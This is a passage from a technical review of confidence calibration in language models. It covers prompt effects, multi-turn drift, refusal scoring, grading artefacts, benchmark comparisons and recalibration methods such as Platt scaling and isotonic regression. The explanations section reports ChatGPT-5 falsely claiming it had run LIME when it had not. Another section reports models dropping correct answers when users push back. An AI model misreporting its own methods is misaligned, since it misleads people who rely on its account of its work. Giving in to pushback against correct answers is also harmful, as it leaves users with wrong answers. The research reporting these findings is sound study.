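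Every context affects the confidence a model assigns to its tokens. If a system will use a model's confidence in its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend measuring token confidence under the prompt that produced those answers.

### Scales, rewordings and different answers

A model's stated confidence depends on the scale it is given. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that on a scale from 0 to 100, three numbers made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, models still gave numbers near the top. On that scale, a response of 95 converts to a probability of (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875, compared with 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 100.

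Rating confidence from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual scale for every model, but the improvement varied. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, adjusted for task difficulty, with 1 as the ideal. The change raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89, so the gap between them shrank from 0.10 to 0.06.

Models can remain highly overconfident when the request for their confidence is reworded. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five open models hard questions with ten options, then asked for their confidence as either a decimal or a percentage. With the decimal wording, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. With the percentage wording, all five models were still overconfident, and for four of them the gap changed by less than 10 points. The finding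 that these models are overconfident on hard questions therefore doesn't depend on one wording, but a ranking of models within 10 points of each other might. In *I-CALM* (2026), rewording the prompt had even less effect on GPT-4o mini, making little difference to the calibration of its stated confidence on a set of factual questions.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, turned these concerns into three measures that don't require knowing which answers are right. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the prompt changes but the meaning of the answer doesn't. For the other two, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Let G be the largest group for a question and H the smallest, and let D be the average difference in confidence between answers from two groups. Then

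stability = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence within G

sensitivity = average of |D(G, H) − D(G, G)|

Suppose a model explains a pump failure three times. Two answers name a worn seal, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and one names a blocked inlet, with a confidence of 0.5. The worn-seal answers are the larger group, G, and their confidences have a standard deviation of 0.1, so stability is 0.9. The confidences in G differ from the one in H by 0.4 and 0.2, so D(G, H) is the average, 0.3. D(G, G) is 0.1 rather than 0.2 because it includes each answer's comparison with itself. Sensitivity is D(G, H) minus D(G, G), or 0.2.

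Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 models. On a set of science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness and 1.00 for stability, but only 0.03 for sensitivity, meaning it hardly changed when the model gave a different answer. High robustness and stability are weak evidence that a confidence score is good, since a constant confidence of 95% would get full marks for both. Standard measures can also miss the problem. In a simulation, a score based only on each question's difficulty, regardless of the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

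Rewording an instruction seems to matter much less than leaving it out, which would explain why the robustness results appear to conflict with Kim and Kang's. Token probabilities scored 0.94 for robustness on the science questions, which means a typical spread of only 0.06 across ten prompts. But all ten prompts told the model to give only a short answer, and adding that instruction caused most of the shift in Kim and Kang's experiment.

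Kim and Kang also gave models answers to rate. On trivia questions, models were 11 points more confident in a correct answer when it used the dataset's preferred spelling than when it used another accepted spelling. Across all four datasets, they were only 6 points more confident in the preferred correct answer than in a plausible wrong one. A model rating another model's explanation could favor familiar phrasing in the same way, so comparing such ratings requires explanations written in a similar style.

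### Drift over a conversation

Most calibration tests use a single question and reply, but people often ask for an explanation afterwards. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated ECE separately for each turn. After a model answered, they sent a message designed to persuade it to change its answer. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence on trivia questions.

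| Model | First turn | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Llama is the best calibrated of the three in the first turn, but Gemma is in the second.

Friendly conversations also affect confidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models guess a city from a growing list of clues. In one test, they replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange in which the model asked whether this was a valid hint and the user said yes. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models gave its guess a 74% probability of being true beforehand, 85% after the empty exchange and 83% after a real clue, so its confidence depended partly on the length of the conversation.

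The researchers also put the same clues into a single summary. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the smaller Llama's stated confidence fell from 87% to 73% while the larger one's rose from 81% to 88%, so which model looked more confident depended on the format.

There is little good evidence on longer conversations with current commercial models. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked neutral follow-up questions over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly moved, and GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.36 to 0.63. But the study used only 15 questions per model, and a third of them were open-ended, with no single right answer.

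The control condition also casts doubt on the calibration figures. When Gemini answered the same questions repeatedly in separate conversations, its ECE fell from 0.33 to almost zero, although its confidence barely changed. Its accuracy would have had to rise sharply to produce that fall, but nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, so the fall is probably an artefact of the measurement.

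### Refusals and unreadable confidences

Sometimes a model gives no usable confidence. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, with one wording of the questions, Mistral 7B produced a readable number only 0.2% to 4.6% of the time on three of five datasets. With other wordings, it usually produced one. Averaging over the wordings would have shown a passable rate of 60% to 70%. When Kim and Kang ran a variant of the fixed-answer experiment with a 0–100 scale, they could keep only 26% of Llama 3 8B's replies, but at least 99% of every other model's.

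Dropping such cases is a problem when they are harder than the rest. Suppose two models are given 100 questions with four options each. On 60 easy questions, both state 90% confidence and get 54 right. On the 40 hard ones, model A states 70% confidence and gets 12 right. Model B refuses 30 of the hard questions. On the other 10, it also states 70% confidence and gets 3 right, the same accuracy as model A on hard questions.

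| Model and treatment of refusals | Cases | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no refusals | 100 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| B, refusals dropped | 70 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| A, only the questions that B answered | 70 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| B, refusals count as random guesses at 25% | 100 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| B, refusals count as wrong answers at 0% | 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With refusals dropped, model B looks almost three times better calibrated, but on the questions both models answered there is no difference between them.

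ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a randomly chosen answer with a confidence of 25%, because excluding refusals would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions. In the example, this takes away some of B's advantage on the Brier score. It doesn't help with ECE, since a random guess at 25% is perfectly calibrated. The rule can even reward refusals. Each one scores 0.1875 on average, which improves the total of any model that does worse than that when it answers.

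The choice matters because, in that benchmark, GPT-5 Nano gave no valid answer in 112 of 600 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered every time. Across all models, most refusals came on questions about the exact words of books, and most of those refusals were over copyright, so a refusal doesn't always mean the model is uncertain.

Counting refusals as wrong answers with 0% confidence is even more generous, because each one gets a perfect Brier score. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a similar effect with a logarithmic score, where an abstention at zero confidence scores as well as the best-scored wrong answer. One model trained with that score abstained on 34.5% of the questions in one dataset.

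Although no single rule solves the problem of refusals and unreadable replies, the safest approach is to report how many each model gave, then compare the models on the questions they all answered.

### Grading rules, definitions and bins

A grading rule can make a model look overconfident by marking right answers wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step before choosing an option, but kept a grader that looked for the answer at the start of the reply. Measured accuracy on science questions fell from 80% to 14%. It recovered completely when each model finished the same reply with a single letter. Comparing confidence with the first set of grades would have shown severe overconfidence that didn't exist.

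Stricter grading can also make one confidence score look better calibrated relative to another. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on three of their datasets. In the first context, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it. The lower accuracy was therefore closer to token confidence and further from stated confidence, which changed the difference between their ECEs by 0.18. In the third context, both scores were already too high, so both ECEs rose and the difference changed by only 0.005.

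Grading errors can also affect AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that any bias shared by the confidence score and the grader will distort AUROC systematically. Suppose a score gives long explanations low confidence and a judge tends to mark long explanations wrong. The score will then appear to detect errors even if length has nothing to do with correctness, and more data won't remove this bias.

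Token confidence can be defined in two ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the letter A, 0.10 to the other option letters together, and 0.60 to words such as "The". Its token confidence in A is 0.30 if all tokens count, or 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 if only the option letters count. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and wording, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice of definition changed ECE by 0.15 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.89 with one definition and 0.07 with the other.

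The number of bins usually matters less. Kim and Kang found the same number of flips with anything from 5 to 50 bins. But the bin count can decide a close comparison. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a score read from the models' internal activity. With 15 bins, stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE (0.037 against 0.050), but with 10 bins the two were practically tied (0.033 and 0.034).

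### A checklist for comparing models

Explanations require choices about order and length that short answers don't. An explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first. For GPT-3.5, Becker and Soatto's weighted score was less well calibrated when the explanation came after the answer. Length matters because longer explanations can impress human readers without being more accurate, and a word limit can cut off a confidence stated at the end of the reply.

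The fixed-answer design also works for explanations. Researchers can keep a model's explanation and its faithfulness label the same and ask for the confidence in a different way. If the confidence changes, the explanation can't be the cause. Running this check on a small sample from each model shows whether the planned comparison is likely to hold under a different protocol.

The checklist combines recommendations by Kim and Kang and Karmakar and Chatterjee with the additional items for explanations.

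| Choice | Hold fixed across models | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Target event | One event, such as "the explanation is faithful", and one test for it | The test, the rule for success and each model's share of true cases |
| Prompt and scale | The same instructions, range and labels | The full prompt, and whether the order of the models holds under a second wording |
| Order | Whether the answer, explanation or confidence comes first | The order, and whether the model reasoned beforehand |
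| Length | The same word limit, with enough room for the confidence | Average length for each model, and results for explanations of similar length |
| Conversation | The same turn and the same earlier messages | Results for each turn separately |
| Sampling | Temperature and number of samples | Both settings, and the exact model version |
| Token confidence | The context and the way of combining probabilities | The text before the answer and the formula |
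| Judge | The same judge and instructions, with model names and confidences hidden | Agreement with human graders, and whether the judge is related to a model under test |
| Missing cases | One rule for refusals and unreadable replies | Counts for each model, and results on the cases all models completed |
| Measures | The same bins and version of the Brier score | ECE, AUROC and Brier score, with intervals for the differences between models |

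## How calibration differs between models

A common protocol makes it possible to compare two models, but they can be "equally calibrated" in several senses. They may have the same average error, for instance if both overstate their accuracy by ten percentage points. They may be equally good at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Or their answers at any given confidence, such as 90%, may be right equally often. Someone who switches models but keeps the rule "accept anything at 90% or above" relies on this third sense.

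*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, and 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence that high for 97 of its 123 answers, and 94.8% of those were right. Of Fable 5's 13 errors, 8 were among the 26 answers it rated below 90.

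The size of this difference is uncertain. Runs of the same question aren't independent, and the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, for example when a date was in a different format. One answer key required a detail that the question hadn't asked for, and only three of the six models supplied it.

### How pooling misleads

Pooling several models' answers can create a correlation between confidence and correctness that none of the models has, or reverse one that they all have. The models in this table are invented, and each answers 100 questions.

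| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for all 100 | 90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 for all 100 | 60 | 0.50 |
| A and B pooled | | 150 of 200 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 for 50, 0.6 for 50 | 35 and 45 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.8 for 50, 0.9 for 50 | 15 and 25 | 0.60 |
| C and D pooled | | 120 of 200 | 0.34 |

Models A and B never vary their confidence, so the pooled AUROC of 0.70 only reflects that A is more confident and more accurate than B. Models C and D each give higher confidence to answers that are more often right. But D is more confident and less accurate than C, so in the pooled sample wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

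To avoid this, one can calculate the AUROC separately for each model and average the results. The pooled AUROC matters only to someone who must choose between answers from different models.

### Accuracy within a calibration ranking

Confidence Bench, the set of 200 private multiple-choice questions from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers four subjects: physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. The last two columns of the table measure calibration and usefulness more directly than the Brier score does. "Gain" is q(1 − q) minus the Brier score, where q is the model's overall accuracy. It measures how much the model's stated confidences improve on always stating q.

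| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.075 |
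| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | −0.007 |
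| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | −0.120 |

Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses at 25% confidence, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. Their confidence was so misleading that it worsened their scores more than their much higher accuracy improved them.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so Gemini 3.1 Pro ties for first place on it but ranks sixth among the models on ECE. Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't the best calibrated, but they base this on unrounded Brier scores that differ by less than the variation between runs. The gains of 0.040 and 0.079 are a better reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.6's confidence.

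The gains for GPT-5 Mini and Nano are probably too high, because these models often gave no valid answer and the benchmark's rule for refusals can inflate their results. The comparison with the volunteer is also inexact, because the volunteer had internet access and one minute per question.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so two models with the same ECE could need opposite corrections. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four subjects, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was overconfident in every subject except the unknowable facts.

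### The effect of difficulty

Whether a model is overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

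Such tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, then guesses their age at death. It also states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability. For a guess g and a margin of r years, it is

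P = Σ S(i) · d(i), summed over ages i from g − r to g + r

Here S(i) is the chance that the person reaches age i, and d(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. With a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave an average of 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, so it doesn't require a motive such as vanity. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.35 + 0.5p, where p is its real chance of being right. Its confidence will be 80% when p is 90%, and 60% when p is 50%.

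This complicates comparisons, because the same test is harder for a weaker model. If two models both follow this formula but one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, the first will look underconfident and the second overconfident. LifeEval mostly avoids the problem because even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time, and the models were right between 48.4% and 54.5% of the time.

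The models differed much more in confidence than in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 53.4% and was right 53.8% of the time, while Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% and was right 53.0% of the time. They also differed in how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3.

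### A trait of the model or a signal about the answer

A stated confidence can reflect the model's general habits, the particular answer, or both. Lee (2026) separates the two in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a case study of six models. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers about happiness in a biology exam, and the models had to match each answer to its author's age and sex. The answers don't fit stereotypes, since the youngest writer's is the most formal and the oldest writer's is about hockey tickets.

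The first three columns of numbers come from sessions without background information. The correlation between confidence and correctness also uses data from three conditions with a different introduction or an extra instruction.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.87 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
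| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.64 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.73 | +0.38 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.86 | +0.60 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.23 | 0.88 | +0.65 | 0.02 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 was the most confident of the six models but the least accurate, while Claude Fable 5 was nearly always right. Confidence differed a lot between models but was a poor guide to whether a particular match was right. Sending low-confidence matches to a human reviewer would have helped slightly for Fable 5 but been counterproductive for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o.

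GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy were almost equal, so it looks much better calibrated than GPT-4o, but its confidence didn't separate right matches from wrong ones.

The study uses only three texts, on one topic and in one language. If a model's confidence is always highest for the hockey text, its correlation will depend mainly on whether it gets that text right. The significance tests for the correlations also treat the three matches in a session as independent, which they aren't. The results show that confidence can behave like a trait, but not how often it does.

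Larger studies also tested two of these models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on whether 198 portraits were real photographs. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. The next table gives mean confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

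| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| Matching texts to authors | +1 | −27 |
| Financial questions, relevant documents only | +16 | +2 |
| Financial questions, full folder | +19 | +8 |
| Settling open conjectures | +51 (Sol Ultra) | – |

Fable 5 was less confident relative to its accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol in all four rows that include both models, so the difference between them seems consistent. But each model's calibration error varies. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average for portraits but far too confident about financial documents.

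The conjectures are an extreme case of overconfidence, partly because of how they were selected. Khaitan and colleagues had the model list problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Selecting for high confidence favours cases where the confidence is too high, so some overconfidence was to be expected. The mean stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only 9 of the 87 problems (10.3%). Its stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used the same method.

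Newer models were better calibrated on the portraits. Kim and colleagues tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new releases about four weeks later. Most of the June models were overconfident, with Llama 4 Maverick the furthest off at 29 points, while the confidence of all five newer models was within 6 points of their accuracy. The difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers was at most 7.8 points for the June models, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3 for Fable 5 and 12.4 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Even the largest of these differences is small for anyone trying to spot a wrong answer.

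Similar evidence comes from models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models and finds that newer models' stated confidence is better calibrated under its prompts. The prompts improved calibration in both generations, so the newer models' calibration is partly due to the prompts.

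### Stability under challenge

Models also differ in whether they keep a right answer when a user doubts it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!" The table shows how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong ones became right.

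| Model | Right at first | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" | Corrected after each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | 7 and 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | 6 and 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | 10 and 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | 12 and 18 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally accurate at first but had opposite weaknesses. GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers after a mild question and 23% after a flat contradiction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 7% and 71%. A test that used only one of these replies would therefore have ranked the two models in the reverse of their order under the other. Some of the changes may be random, since the study had no neutral follow-up for comparison.

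In a third conversation, Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence x from 1 to 100, which they added to the model's score if its answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. They interpret Gemini 3 Pro's total of 13,795, the highest of the four, as a sign of good calibration. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would get 13,800 by stating 100 every time. The scoring rule isn't proper, because if the chance of being right is p, the expected score is x(2p − 1), which is highest at x = 100 whenever p is above one half. The other three models all scored higher than they would have by always stating 100, which suggests that their confidence carried more information than Gemini's.

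### Explanations

The quality of a model's explanations can differ from the quality of its judgement. After each matching session, Lee revealed the correct authors and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, but this self-criticism was not a sign of reliability, because the model had been the least accurate and the most confident.

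Models also differ in whether a right answer makes a faithful explanation more likely. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops, and score each field or word by how much it mattered to the decision. They then removed the highest-scoring parts, from 10% to 90% of the total, and had the models decide again. They measured faithfulness by the area under the curve of performance against the share removed. If the scores are faithful, performance drops quickly and the area is small.

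For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the area was 0.47 smaller when the decision was right than when it was wrong, a large difference given that the area for self-explanations averaged between 0.13 and 0.32. The difference shrank to 0.09 when the prompt included ten worked examples. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was never more than 0.05.

The measure alone doesn't explain the result. It can count against an explanation that correctly named the words that caused a wrong decision, because removing those words can make the decision right and so raise performance. But importance scores from separate methods, based on altering the records and observing the decisions, showed almost no difference between Claude's right and wrong decisions.

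This matters to anyone using confidence in an answer as a substitute for confidence in its explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a simple prompt, a score that identifies right answers should also identify faithful explanations to some extent, but with the other two models it would probably be useless for that. This is an inference, because Teofili and colleagues compared faithfulness with correctness, not with stated confidence. The inference fits the earlier finding that the link between confidence labels and faithfulness varies between models.

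The ranking of the models also depended on the type of explanation. ChatGPT-5 gave the most faithful importance scores, while Claude was best at proposing edits that would reverse its decision. When the researchers asked how the models had produced their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME, an established method that tests many altered inputs. It had not, and some of its replies described the scores as placeholders.

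### Possible causes

Larger size doesn't by itself reliably improve calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model of each generation has the lower Brier score, although GPT-5 Mini and Nano both score better than GPT-5 Low. But larger models are usually more accurate, and accuracy also lowers the Brier score. The larger model has the better ECE in only three of the five comparisons between Claude or Gemini models of the same generation. In LifeEval, Llama 3.1 70B had a worse ECE (0.185) than Llama 3.1 8B (0.142).

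The evidence that reasoning before answering helps is somewhat better. GPT-5 Low, Standard and High are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and their Brier scores were 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121. Increasing effort from low to standard seems to have helped, but the difference is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and high effort brought no further improvement.

In LifeEval, the five reasoning models had a mean ECE of 0.037 and the six ordinary chat models had a mean of 0.150, although the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy. The groups also differ in age, size and training. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because the company built its reasoning model, R1, and its chat model, V3, on the same base model. R1 had an ECE of 0.031 and V3 had 0.124.

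The other main suspect is training by reward, in which developers adjust a model to produce outputs that score well. Suppose answer A is right with a probability of 0.7 and answer B with 0.3, and the model chooses A with probability p. If its training consists of predicting text in which A appears 70% of the time, the best p is 0.7, which is calibrated. If the training instead rewards right answers, the expected reward is

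0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1, so the training pushes token confidence towards 100% while accuracy stays at 70%. Lee cites Xie and colleagues, who found that confidence was calibrated after training on example texts but too high after several kinds of reward training.

Stated confidence could be less reliable for a different reason. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters may prefer answers that sound sure, and Saadat and Nemzer suspect that rewarding agreeable replies teaches models to give in when challenged. Neither study tested these ideas.

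The DeepSeek comparison shows that reward training doesn't always make stated confidence less well calibrated, since developers also used rewards to teach R1 to reason. The kind of reward may matter more than whether one is used. A reward based on the Brier score, for example, would favour honest probabilities. To separate the effect of the reward from that of longer reasoning, researchers would have to test the same model before and after reward training, with the same amount of reasoning each time.

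## Recalibrating a score and reusing it on another model

If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 76% of the time, recalibration can often correct the confidence scores without changing the model. It uses labelled cases to fit a function, or map, that turns each raw confidence into a corrected probability.

### Three maps

The simplest map replaces each label with the share of cases with that label that turned out true. In the earlier example of 300 explanations, "high" would become 75%, "medium" 60% and "low" 55%. For a score with many values, one first sorts the cases into bins of equal size. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) puts at least ten cases in each bin.

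Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, draws a smooth curve with two constants. It uses the same log-odds formula as the recalibration of the pump explanation:

new = σ(a · logit(old) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Changing the constant b moves all the confidences up or down, and changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together. Fitting sets a and b to the values that make the observed outcomes most probable.

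Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the raw confidence rises. It starts from the observed rates and merges neighbouring values wherever the lower confidence has the higher success rate.

Suppose a model states one of four confidences for each of 200 answers.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Observed frequency | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
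| 0.6 | 20 of 50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The Platt fit gives a = 0.83 and b = −0.67. A stated confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, so the new log-odds are 0.83 × 2.20 − 0.67 = 1.15, a probability of 0.76. Isotonic regression merges the middle two rows because the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50. It assigns both rows 0.55, since 55 of their 100 answers are right.

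The frequency map gives a stated 70% a higher probability than a stated 80%. That is probably a mistake, since the ten-point dip is only about one standard error with 50 cases in each row. The maps also treat new values differently. For a stated confidence of 0.95, Platt scaling gives 0.85, isotonic regression usually repeats its highest value of 0.80, and the frequency map has no entry.

Isotonic regression is flexible, so it can fit noise in small samples (*On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks*, 2018). Platt scaling guards against extreme results by replacing the targets of 1 for true cases and 0 for false ones with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of true and false cases (*Probability Calibration Trees*, 2018). With 20 true cases and 5 false ones, these targets are 0.95 and 0.14.

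Any map has to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the cases used to fit it. The same is true of the frequency map, so a perfect result on those cases doesn't show that either map will be calibrated on new ones.

### What a map can't repair

If the slope a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. If the raw confidence carries no information, the fitted a is about zero and every case gets roughly the overall success rate. If a is clearly negative, higher confidence went with fewer right answers, as it did on the corrupted electricity data. Reversing the order might then help, but only for inputs of that kind.

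Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties. In the example, merging the middle rows raises it from 0.64 to 0.65 because a tie counts for more than a pair in the wrong order, but the ranking is still weak.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows how much of a model's error can come from the scale of its scores. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models that had no extra training by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three models that had extra training by only 0.001 to 0.007. It hardly affected how well any of the models ranked the cases.

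### Pinocchio, a separate model that predicts correctness

When a model's own confidence ranks its answers badly, a different score is needed. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to estimate the probability that another model's response is correct, given the question, any images that belong to it, and the response. Pinocchio needs nothing from inside the other model, so it works with commercial models that hide their word probabilities.

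An outside model isn't necessarily worse at predicting whether a model will answer correctly than the model itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama's answers were right 78.2% of the time.

Pinocchio's training data consisted of 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the weaker GPT-5 mini. The responses came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which use images. Hayes and colleagues put all responses to the same question in either the training set or the test set. The next table gives results for 1,953 test responses.

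| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and response length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error in the stated confidence but did not improve its weak ranking of responses. About 53% of the responses were correct, so always predicting 53% would give a Brier score of 0.249. The rescaled confidence improves on that score by only 0.017, compared with 0.085 for Pinocchio.

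Pinocchio has a better Brier score than the stated confidence, despite its higher ECE, because it separates right answers from wrong ones much better. This makes Pinocchio the better starting point, since a recalibration map could reduce its ECE but couldn't make the stated confidence much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

The isotonic result looks too good. With about 1,000 fresh cases, even a perfectly calibrated score would usually have an ECE above 0.009 by chance, so the test may have included some of the cases used for fitting.

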